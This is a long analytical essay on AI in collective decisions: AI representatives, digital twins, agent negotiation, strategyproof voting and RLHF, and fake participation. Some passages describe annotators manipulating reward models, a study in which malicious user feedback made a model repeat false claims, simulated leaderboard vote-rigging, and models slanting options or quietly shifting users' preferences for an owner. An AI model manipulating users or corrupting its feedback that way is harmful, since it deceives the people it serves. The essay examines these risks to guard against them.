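The same gap exists in simulation-augmented generation, a recent proposal in which a chatbot would consult simulated members of the public before answering a question such as whether to bring back national service. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, show how to choose perhaps ten simulated people out of 1,000 so that their replies are proportional. If 30 per cent of the population all strongly like some reply that wasn't chosen, at least three of the ten chosen replies must appeal as strongly to somebody in that 30 per cent. Kraiczy and colleagues say that generative social choice needs too many calls to a language model to work while a user is waiting.

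Their method chose more proportional sets of replies than random selection did, both on political questions and on personal dilemmas from the website Reddit. But they could measure this only against the simulated people. They also leave for later work how to merge the ten replies into one answer. Even if the ten replies were perfectly proportional, a chatbot could still drop the three minority replies from its summary.

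Links from a summary to the original comments, as in Zaghouani's design, would let readers check whether the AI invented or distorted a view. But readers couldn't use these links to find omitted views, because the summary would have no clause for them to link from.

To find what a summary omits, one has to look through the comments for those it doesn't cover. Suppose 300 people each leave a comment and the summary makes five points. If 60 of the uncovered comments express the same view, that group is a fifth of the commenters and is entitled to one of the five points, so the summary isn't proportional. Reading the uncovered comments would also reveal some that no proportional rule protects, such as a single wheelchair user's warning that the new car park has no ramp.

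## Can AI agents speak and bargain for people who are absent?

A summary of every comment still leaves out the people who never sent one. Most of the town's residents won't spend an evening at a meeting about the main street, let alone one for every decision the town makes. An AI representative could go instead. This is an AI agent that states opinions, votes or bargains for a particular person. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay on how settlers might design a government from scratch, distinguishes AI representatives from AI advisers, which help someone make up her mind but leave the decision to her. She can ignore an adviser that misunderstands her, but she may never find out that a representative has misunderstood her.

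### What makes a representative faithful?

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) judges an agent by the outcome the group reaches. An agent is faithful if it leads the group to the outcome its person would have led it to, or to one that is worth just as much to the members. Jarrett and colleagues argue that the simplest standard, requiring the agent to say exactly what the person would have said, can be both too strict and too lax. Nina might write "ban cars at weekends" where her agent writes "close the street on Saturdays and Sundays", and nobody would care. But small differences that do matter can build up over several rounds of discussion until the group reaches a different outcome.

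More exactly, let V be the list of benefits that members can expect when Nina takes part, and V′ the list when her agent replaces her. The measure is the largest gap between V and V′ over a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. The score depends heavily on which procedures are in the set. If the only one is majority vote and the town splits 60 to 40, one ballot changes nothing, so an agent that cast Nina's vote at random would get a perfect score. The same agent would fail if the set also included letting one randomly drawn ballot decide, because that ballot could be Nina's.

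Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions that 2,290 people in the United Kingdom had held through the Habermas Machine. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict each participant's critique of a draft group statement. The models received the question, the draft and the participant's opinion as input. The researchers tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. On a wealth tax, one participant wrote that some tax should be mandatory but that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger model produced a similar critique, in favour of the tax but against making it so severe that people left. The smaller one produced only a comment that the draft captured the issue well.

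The researchers then gave the Habermas Machine these critiques in place of the real ones and compared the revised statements. The trained models' critiques caused little or no loss of predicted agreement, whether they replaced one participant's critiques or the whole group's. Critiques from untrained models did clearly worse.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Another model predicted how much participants would agree with each statement, and no person rated the statements. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlying critiques, so a bad substitute for one person may do little damage. Each agent also worked from an opinion its person had just written, so nobody was really absent. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the agents to simulate decisions and improve procedures, not to replace people.

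### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where the users really can stay away. It works like this:

1. An agent interviews its user and writes whatever seems worth keeping into a memory, which is a plain text file.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion from memory. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and then it interviews her about that topic first.
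3. The agent reads the other opinions, adds a candidate group statement if it thinks an important position is missing, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner.
4. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the website works out the winner again. A weekly email shows her the agent's action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent her.

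By May 2026 the website had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a fresh interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

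Agents with more text in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. The similarity also didn't come from using a single model, because agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a variety of models, scored 0.747. An agent without specific information to draw on seems to write what language models usually write about the topic. But only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views to begin with.

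Low and colleagues also asked whether the winning statements were useful. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten discussions, with two AI models as judges. To measure how representative a statement was, each judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between that statement and one a model had written in a single request. Each judge also scored how actionable the statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table gives the first judge's result, then the second's.

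| Method | Preferred to the single request | Actionable (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Single request | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Single request to "be specific" | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which a statement that names who must do what, and by when, will lose some of the people who would have accepted a vaguer one. This is plausible, and the first judge's scores fit it well. The second judge's scores hardly do, because they put the specific statement only six points behind Habermolt's. Since the two AI judges disagree so much, it would be worth asking the users.

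However, only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the website had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the website has no way to distinguish them from users who never checked. An edit also doesn't show whether a user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind. Correcting the agent's memory affects only what it writes from then on. If it has already misrepresented her in twenty discussions, she has to find and fix each one herself, so an agent that saves her more time by joining more discussions can also leave her more to correct.

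### Can a group of agents disagree like people?

Flechtner tested how groups of five AI agents deliberate, in 1,980 runs. The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies, so there were human answers to compare with. The agents used late-2025 models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two thirds of the runs they discussed the topic for two rounds, and in the rest they only answered a survey twice.

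The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed. It is the test of shared understanding mentioned earlier, which compares people's ratings of considerations with their rankings of policies. Let c be the correlation between two members' ratings and p the correlation between their rankings, each from −1 to 1. The index is then

1 − 2 × (the average gap between c and p over all pairs)

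Suppose two residents agree about most of the considerations (c = 0.7) but rank the street plans differently (p = −0.3). The gap is 1, so the pair scores −1. If they talk and their rankings become more similar (p = 0.5), the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.6. Two residents who disagree as much about the considerations as about the plans (c = p = −0.5) get the top score of 1, because their different priorities fully explain their different choices.

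The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies. It rose by 0.029 among the agents, and only when their instructions explained what good deliberation involves. The agents did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but the index fell on contested ones, such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. They scored about the same as people on a measure of respect, justification and engagement.

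The agents also disagreed much less at the start. The average distance between two members' survey answers was about 6.5 for agents, roughly a third of the 18.8 for people. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average only to 9.5. During discussion, people's answers moved closer together, while the agents' moved slightly apart.

Flechtner counts this against AI representatives, including Habermolt's. But the agents in the main study weren't representing anyone. Agents in the same group had the same instructions, and it would be surprising if copies of one model disagreed as much as strangers do. A pilot of 60 discussions tested representation more directly. Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters per topic and gave each agent one cluster's values. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but discussion still didn't raise the index. The agents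 came to agree more about the considerations without changing their policy rankings, whereas people had mostly brought their rankings closer together.

Developers can make agents disagree, but there is no good evidence yet that agents change their positions as the people they represent would. This gap in the evidence matters most when agents argue and then settle on a policy, and less when they only report their users' views and vote, provided they have accurate information about those views.

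### How well can a model predict one person's answers?

Researchers call a model that imitates a specific person a digital twin. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites two early results that looked very good. In one, agents built from people's interviews and surveys reproduced their answers to a standard American social survey 86 per cent as often as the people repeated their own answers. In the other, twins built from more than 500 answers per person were right 71.7 per cent of the time, or about 88 per cent of the human benchmark.

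These figures don't show how much of the accuracy came from information about the person. To find out, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the second project back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers compared the full twins with models given less information about each person.

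| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close a guess is to the person's answer, so guessing 6 when someone answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833. By this measure, adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 basic facts hardly improved accuracy.

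The correlation in the last column matters most for a representative, because it shows whether the model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. Suppose half the town rates weekend closing at 3 and the other half at 5. A model that predicts 4 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.833, but it can't tell a supporter from an opponent. The full twins had the highest correlation, but 0.20 is weak. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as far off as the average from ten real people, so a town could estimate its residents' average view about as well by asking ten of them.

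Other studies use easier baselines. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes. Models trained on some of each person's choices predicted the rest better than a rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. That rule is easy to beat because it assumes that people agree with a whole manifesto. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn where someone disagrees with her party, which a single vote for a party can't express. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

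Predicting a group is easier than predicting an individual, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) found that models could reproduce how Czech voters' choices vary with age and education, but cited accuracy of only 30 to 40 per cent for individuals in simulated surveys. Such a model might forecast an election quite well and still cast the wrong vote for most of the people it represented.

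It isn't clear what the agent should predict. A resident may say she wants the street open to cars although her son has asthma. Her agent could act as a delegate and vote as she says, or act as a trustee and vote for what it takes to be her long-term interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the two approaches using 100 invented Americans. It also records how the model votes when it represents nobody, a baseline that more of these studies should include. A trustee has more room to substitute its own judgement, and if its votes match the baseline, it may be voting for the model's opinions instead of the resident's interests.

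### Deals that cost too much to arrange

People can settle some disagreements by making a deal instead of voting. Suppose playing the drums in the evening is worth 30 to a man, and quiet is worth 50 to his neighbour. If he has a right to play, she could pay him to stop. Any payment between 30 and 50 leaves both better off, and together they gain 20. But if it costs 25 to find out what each would accept, write the deal down and check that he keeps to it, the deal isn't worth making and he goes on drumming. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Ronald Coase, a Nobel-winning economist, argued that people could settle many such conflicts privately if transaction costs were low.

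If arranging the deal is free, the two still have to agree on a price. The Nash bargaining solution picks the payment p that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal:

(p − 30) × (50 − p)

A payment of 35 gives 5 × 15 = 75, and a payment of 40 gives the maximum, 10 × 10 = 100. So she pays 40 and each person gains 10. John Nash proved in 1950 that his solution is the only one that leaves no joint gain unused, treats people in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each person measures benefit, and doesn't change when deals that weren't chosen become unavailable.

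In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier proposes that AI agents could make such deals cheap enough to replace many blunt rules. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that charges diesel lorries a high price to enter the street, and each lorry's agent either pays or sends the lorry another way. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop the price to zero so that she can get to hospital. The British funding agency ARIA is already funding research on this idea. In a programme thesis for the agency, Obadia (2026) envisages agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify deals cheaply. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists also expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically.

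Easy communication removes only some of the obstacles to a deal. The neighbour would pay up to 50 but has a reason to claim a limit of 35, while the drummer would accept 30 but has a reason to demand 45. If both agents stick to these positions, there is no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and either value might be the higher one, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

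The problem gets worse with more people, since one homeowner can hold up a building project by demanding a fortune. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer that the developer can accept or reject. Everyone gets the same price, so he thinks owners do best by being honest. That is true only if an owner's own entry can't affect the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. If they enter those sums, the price must be 30 each for all of them to accept. If the third owner enters 45 instead, the price rises to 45 each, the developer still accepts because the total is only 135, and she gets 15 more. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would discourage this because an owner who claimed $10 million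 to block a project would owe tax on that amount.

One reader of the essay objects that some transaction costs are useful. Writing a job application by hand takes effort, so an employer can infer that the applicant is serious, but with AI a tailored application takes almost no effort. If agents could lodge a demand about every noise and smell without any effort from the people they represent, it might become harder to tell who really minded.

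### What happens when agents negotiate

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade real goods on behalf of its staff. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees in San Francisco each got a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled for a week without them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service.

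ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that the company also ran three other versions of the market without telling anyone. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item than Haiku, saved buyers $2.45 and closed about two more deals per person. The average deal was worth only about $22, so these price gaps are sizeable. People with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were doing worse.

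The random assignment makes this good evidence that a better agent gets better terms. But the traders were colleagues at one company, which was testing its own products. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an older study with weaker models, found a smaller effect. When a weak agent bought from a strong one, the buyer paid roughly 2 per cent more than when both agents were strong.

Information can matter as much as ability. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), suppliers' agents that knew more than the purchasers' agents opened with higher demands, conceded less and took more of the gain. In one setting with a moderate information gap, the agents almost never reached a deal. There were only three runs for each group, so the results suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size.

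The stronger side in a bargain doesn't always take all it could. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents' bargains with the predictions of game theory. When sellers had a much stronger position, one standard theory predicts that buyers get 13 to 20 per cent of the gain, but the AI buyers got around half. The agents seem to lean towards even splits. This would help people in weak positions if it lasted, but owners who wanted tougher agents would have good reason to train the habit out of them.

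Agents also bargain worse when their user is away, according to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). Across seven bargaining games, a user who took part raised the agent's payout by 13.7 per cent on average. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. Consulting the user once at the start recovered about half of the gain. This fits with the results from Habermolt, where opinions were more distinctive after a fresh interview. The effect of taking part varied by model, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it was too small to be reliable.

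Having a user present had no significant effect in the two games where both sides can gain by trading things they value differently. It mattered most in simpler games such as haggling over a price, where any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Users therefore seem to have helped their agents take a larger share rather than find better deals for both sides.

### Bargains start from what people already have

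A deal also depends on what happens without one. If the law gives the drummer's neighbour a right to quiet, he would have to pay her at least 50 to be allowed to drum, which is worth only 30 to him. He won't, so the evening is quiet, as it was when she paid him 40, but now she keeps the 40.

Wealth can change the outcome as well as the payment. If he has the right to play and she has only 20 to spend, she can't buy his silence, even though the noise bothers her as much as before. Giving her the right to quiet would protect her, unless she needed money so badly that she sold that right for less than 30. Krier himself raises this problem with the case of a poor farmer who needs cash and so accepts a small payment to let a rich factory pollute his land.

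Power affects the payment in a similar way. Suppose that without a deal the drummer would buy a bigger drum kit, which would do her 70 worth of harm through noise and still be worth only 30 to him. The Nash payment then rises from 40 to 50, halfway between 30 and 70. The formula splits the gains from making a deal equally, regardless of whether the outcome without a deal was fair or one side made it worse on purpose.

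A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute website, which published the essay, adds that contracts for everything would favour whoever has the better agents, probably the rich. Krier proposes vouchers that would give everybody a decent agent, much as public defenders give everybody a lawyer. He also points out that 10,000 poor residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and name one price for a factory's pollution, which is hard for the residents to do now. These are good answers to the problem of unequal agents, but the neighbour would still have only 20 to spend, even with a voucher for an agent.

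For decisions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have agents negotiate with equal votes regardless of wealth. *Democracy on Mars 3* goes further and imagines AI representatives with equal bargaining power writing the laws. Equal votes keep wealth from determining bargaining power, but they bring back the cycles and conflicting voting rules that Arrow and others studied. Somebody must also decide which questions to settle by price and which by vote. Krier would start from existing legal rights and change them through democratic politics. He describes that process as slow and captured by special interests, but hopes agents can improve it.

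## Can the result be manipulated, and by whom?

The drummer's neighbour could have paid less by pretending that quiet was worth only 35 to her. Voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. The people who run a vote, the developers of a model that drafts the options, and outsiders who shouldn't be taking part can manipulate the result too.

### Voters who don't vote honestly

In the town's first profile, 40 residents rank the street plans A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A, and the other 25 rank them B, C, A. Under plurality, A wins with 40 votes. C's 35 supporters like A least, so they do better by voting for B, which then beats A by 60 to 40. Only 16 of them need to switch for B to win. But B's 25 supporters also like A least, and they could vote for C instead. If both groups switch at once, B gets 35 votes, C gets 25, and A still wins with 40.

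Theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, at least three options can win, and voters may submit any ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator, who always gets her favourite of the options that can win.

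A case with two voters, Ann and Ben, shows why. With Ann's ballot fixed, Ben can make certain plans win by changing his own. If the rule is strategyproof, the winner must always be his favourite of these plans, since otherwise he would submit a ballot that made his favourite win. These plans always include Ann's first choice. The rest of her ranking doesn't affect which plans they are, though this is harder to prove.

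Now suppose Ann ranks the plans A, C, B, and Ben's menu contains only A and B. If Ben ranks them C, B, A, he picks B. If Ann had claimed to like C best, C would have been on the menu and Ben would have picked it. Ann prefers C to B, so a menu of two plans gives her a reason to lie. The menu must therefore contain either Ann's favourite alone or all three plans, and a similar argument shows that it can't switch between the two depending on Ann's ranking. Ann is the dictator in the first case, and Ben is in the second.

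The theorem doesn't show how often these opportunities arise or whether anybody will notice them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters have less reason to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. But they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security. The Habermas Machine is also vulnerable to lying, since it assumes people state their opinions sincerely. Tessler and colleagues say its complexity makes the effects of lying hard to predict, though people who use it repeatedly might learn how to influence the result.

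### Ways to make honesty pay

One way to prevent strategic voting is to draw a single ballot at random and adopt its choice, as Koster and colleagues did in their game. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result, so voters have no reason to misstate their preferences. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when people may have any preferences, only lotteries of this kind are both strategyproof and certain to follow a unanimous choice.

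Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that such a lottery can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best attainable total benefit. The worst case occurs when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. When they tried the lottery on real people's choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share of the best total, because the preferences didn't follow that pattern. But on the chatbot answers, some of the 2,387 annotators would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

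People also have no reason to exaggerate their ratings if the group takes the median and each person just wants the final rating to be close to her own. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wanted. The median is 6 whether she says 3 or 0.

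The same method works for the town if opinions fall on a line from A to C. The median resident wants B, and A's supporters could shift the median only by claiming to want C, which would move the result further from A. The method stops working when opinions don't fit on a line, and it ignores how strongly people care.

Separate votes on separate issues can be strategyproof too, if what people want on one issue doesn't depend on the others. This condition fails when a resident wants the street closed only if the town builds a car park. Even when the condition holds, the combined result generally isn't guaranteed to be Pareto efficient, according to Stanford's chapter, so everyone might prefer another package.

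A group can use payments to make honesty in each person's interest and still take account of how much people care. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person states what every option is worth to her in money. The group picks the option with the highest total, and anyone whose claims changed the result pays an amount equal to what everyone else lost from the change.

| | Keep the street open | Close it at weekends |
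|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 |
| Cara | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |

The street stays open. Without Ann, weekend closing would have won, which is worth 40 to Ben and Cara combined, so Ann pays 40. If Ben claims 45 instead of 30, weekend closing wins by 55 to 50. Ann then loses 50 and Cara gains 10, so Ben pays the difference, 40, for a result worth 30 to him.

Ben and Cara can still cheat together. If each claims 100, weekend closing wins by 200 to 50. It would still have won if either of them had stayed out, so neither pays anything. The town also can't give Ann's 40 to Ben and Cara, because they would then have a reason to raise their claims to make her pay more. Payments also favour the rich, as they do in any market.

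The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) explains that finding each participant's effect on the others usually means solving an extra optimisation problem for each of them, and that a central body has to collect and redistribute the money. A literal version for a chatbot with 1,000 annotators would require working out how the model would have behaved without each of them.

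### Annotators who steer a reward model

People can also gain by lying when their comparisons train a chatbot. In the town's cyclic profile, six residents who rank B, C, A can change the Borda winner from A to C by claiming to prefer C to B, which benefits them because they prefer C to A. If a reward model ranks answers by Borda score, annotators could likewise keep answer A from ranking first by lying when they compare B with C, even though A isn't in that comparison.

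*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who each want the finished model to suit them. One example has two annotators and two answers. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy and Ben only about friendliness.

| | Accuracy (Ann's benefit) | Friendliness (Ben's benefit) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
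| Answer 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, a method that maximises total benefit picks Answer 1. But if Ann pretends to dislike friendliness as much as Ben likes it, their opinions on it cancel out and only accuracy counts. The method then picks Answer 2, so Ann's benefit rises to 0.75 and Ben's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case a single annotator can ruin the result almost completely by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, including her.

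They also proved that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best attainable total, which is 1 per cent with 100 annotators. The proof turns the training problem into an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof rules for that election either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter's favourite answer may be nearly worthless to the other 99 annotators, and the two fixed options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

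As a compromise, they propose estimating how much weight each annotator puts on every feature of an answer, then using the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain falls by about half when everybody makes four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that a developer can adjust each feature independently, but more thorough answers are usually longer. The guarantee on total benefit also relies on the median weight being close to the average when there are many annotators. It wouldn't be in the Pell Grant example, because the median weight would be negative however badly the poorer students needed the information.

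Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF. Under their assumptions, the trained model benefits each person as much, on average, as a model that picks a random annotator for each question and gives the answer she chose. If annotators choose consistently, none of them can gain by lying. This result requires the training questions to match the ones users ask, and the model to give each answer about as often as annotators vote for it. Many developers train the model more strongly towards the top-scoring answer. A few false votes could then decide which answer that is, so an annotator might gain by lying.

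Both results are theoretical and don't show whether real annotators lie. An activist rating answers about abortion might lie, but someone paid by the hour to compare recipes has little reason to.

Developers could also reward honest annotators. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which truthful workers gain more influence or pay over time than those who misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a method for cases where nobody can check the truth directly, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match. That may work for spotting factual errors, but on a moral question it would give someone with an unusual view a reason to hide it.

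### Organisers who set the terms

Every voting rule starts from a list of voters, so no rule can decide who belongs on it. Suppose the town also lets 21 commuters vote, who all want to drive down the main street. Option A then has 61 of the 121 first choices, a majority. A common answer is to include everyone the decision affects, but who is affected can depend on the decision. People in the next village, for example, will notice more traffic only if the street closes. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals may be affected too, and somebody else would have to represent them.

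Developers face this question whether or not they discuss it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that RLHF already gives people different amounts of influence, depending on who joins the pool of annotators. Choosing participants at random from a public register stops organisers from picking their friends, but they still choose the register, and some of the people they invite will say no.

The wording of the question can matter just as much. "Should the town close the street for good?" passes by 60 to 40 if a no vote means keeping the street open, and fails by 35 to 65 if a no vote means closing it at weekends. An organiser can also leave out the daytime closure that would have beaten every other option.

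The organiser can also wait for the ballots and then choose a rule. The same votes can elect A under plurality, C in a runoff and B under Borda. Publishing the rule beforehand prevents this, although an organiser with a good opinion poll could still guess which rule will favour her. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined, so publishing the rule may also encourage them to misreport their preferences.

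Controlling the sequence of proposals can be the most powerful way to manipulate the result. Suppose three councillors divide £90,000 among their districts, and each wants as much as possible for her own. The councillor for East chooses what they vote on.

| Proposal (in thousands of pounds) | North | South | East | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First | 45 | 45 | 0 | North, South |
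| Second | 46 | 0 | 44 | North, East |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 89 | South, East |

Each change passes by two votes to one, and East ends up with nearly everything. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this can happen under very general conditions. He considered options that differ along two or more dimensions, and voters who prefer options closer to their own ideal. If every option loses a majority vote to some other option, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

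The theorem assumes that the organiser knows what everybody wants, can propose anything and can hold as many votes as she needs. It also assumes that voters look only at the proposal in front of them. North's councillor would have rejected the first change if she had seen where it was leading. If opinions fall on a single line, there is no such chain of votes, because the median voter's favourite beats every other proposal.

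AI could make some of these assumptions more realistic. A system that predicts everyone's votes and drafts hundreds of proposals gives its operator much of what McKelvey's organiser needs. Letting any member add proposals would make manipulation harder. So would a final vote between the last proposal and the starting point, because North and South would vote to restore the equal split. But East could plan for that vote by proposing 31 for North, nothing for South and 59 for itself, which beats the equal split by two votes to one.

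### Models that lean one way

A model that writes the options has some of an organiser's power. The Habermas Machine might write 32 candidate statements, and Tessler and colleagues say that only a check for exact duplicates ensured any variety among them. If all 32 treated the main street as a question of safety, the residents would choose only between statements about safety.

The best defence is to let participants criticise, revise and reject the drafts, as they did in the experiments. They can then reject a statement they dislike, but they won't find a better one that the model never wrote unless somebody thinks of it. Favoured phrasings are even harder to notice, because each text can seem fine alone. On Habermolt, the agents' stock opening words became obvious only when researchers compared many opinions.

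Errors in predicted votes matter most when they all favour the same side. Suppose the town really prefers B to A by 60 to 40, and a model misjudges 13 per cent of voters, about the rate at which GPT-4o misordered ratings in the abortion survey. If the errors were equally likely for every voter, B would still win by about 57 to 43. But if all the errors were among B's supporters, 11 would be enough to make A win. Developers therefore need to report errors for different groups, because an average error rate can't show whether a prediction system is safe to use.

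Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could track its uncertainty about what each person wants and ask them a question when that uncertainty is high. This would help with people whose opinions are vague, but it would help less when the model is confident and wrong about what someone wants.

A model can also change what people want before they vote. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a user's values and weaknesses could gradually shift her preferences to suit the system's owner while appearing to serve her. Tessler and colleagues think one-to-one coaching carries a particular risk of manipulation because it builds rapport. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This shows that such conversations can change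 minds, although most people would welcome that particular change.

The neutral chatbot in Li and colleagues' trial didn't push people's views in any particular direction, but a chatbot whose owner wanted a particular result might. Having people approve drafts wouldn't prevent this, because someone whose opinion has shifted will sincerely approve a statement that reflects the new opinion.

Independent auditors could test for a slant by giving the system the same opinions with the two sides swapped and checking whether the result swaps too. Private interviews would be harder to audit because each conversation is different, and reading the transcripts would expose opinions that people shared in confidence.

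### Outsiders and fake participants

Fake participation was a problem well before chatbots. In 2017, an American regulator received 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Language models remove one old warning sign, repeated wording, because they can word every comment differently.

In the town, 21 fake accounts would have the same effect as the 21 commuters. Payments don't prevent this, because Ben could register a second account and do Cara's share of the cheating himself. Conitzer and colleagues describe false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can benefit from taking part under several names. They note that it matters for votes over the internet but not for a meeting where people raise their hands.

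A few false votes might change a public ranking of AI models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to simulate the effects of dishonest votes, extra copies of models and prompts chosen to suit a particular model. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and all of them together by up to 45. False votes making up less than 2 per cent of the total were often enough to raise a model two or three places. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons.

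These were simulations, so they don't show that anyone has cheated in this way. But companies have a strong motive to cheat, because rankings affect publicity, funding and sales. Attackers also don't need access to a developer's systems. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model repeat false claims to other users.

Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they also deter people who lack documents or fear being identified. The bridging formula behind Community Notes gives some protection against a one-sided crowd, but it estimates raters' viewpoints from ratings that may not be honest.

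Random selection is probably the strongest defence, because an outsider can't volunteer. If a town draws 100 names from an official register of 10,000 residents, someone who invents a thousand accounts can't get any of them selected. But the other 9,900 residents don't get a vote, and anyone who wants to influence the result has only 100 people to lobby.

Participants at a 2025 retreat held by the Cooperative AI Foundation recommended trying AI tools on low-stakes decisions before more important ones. This limits the damage if something goes wrong. But few people will bother to manipulate a decision about park benches, so a system's success there would be weak evidence that it could withstand an attack on a national vote.

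## What has happened when the public was given a say?

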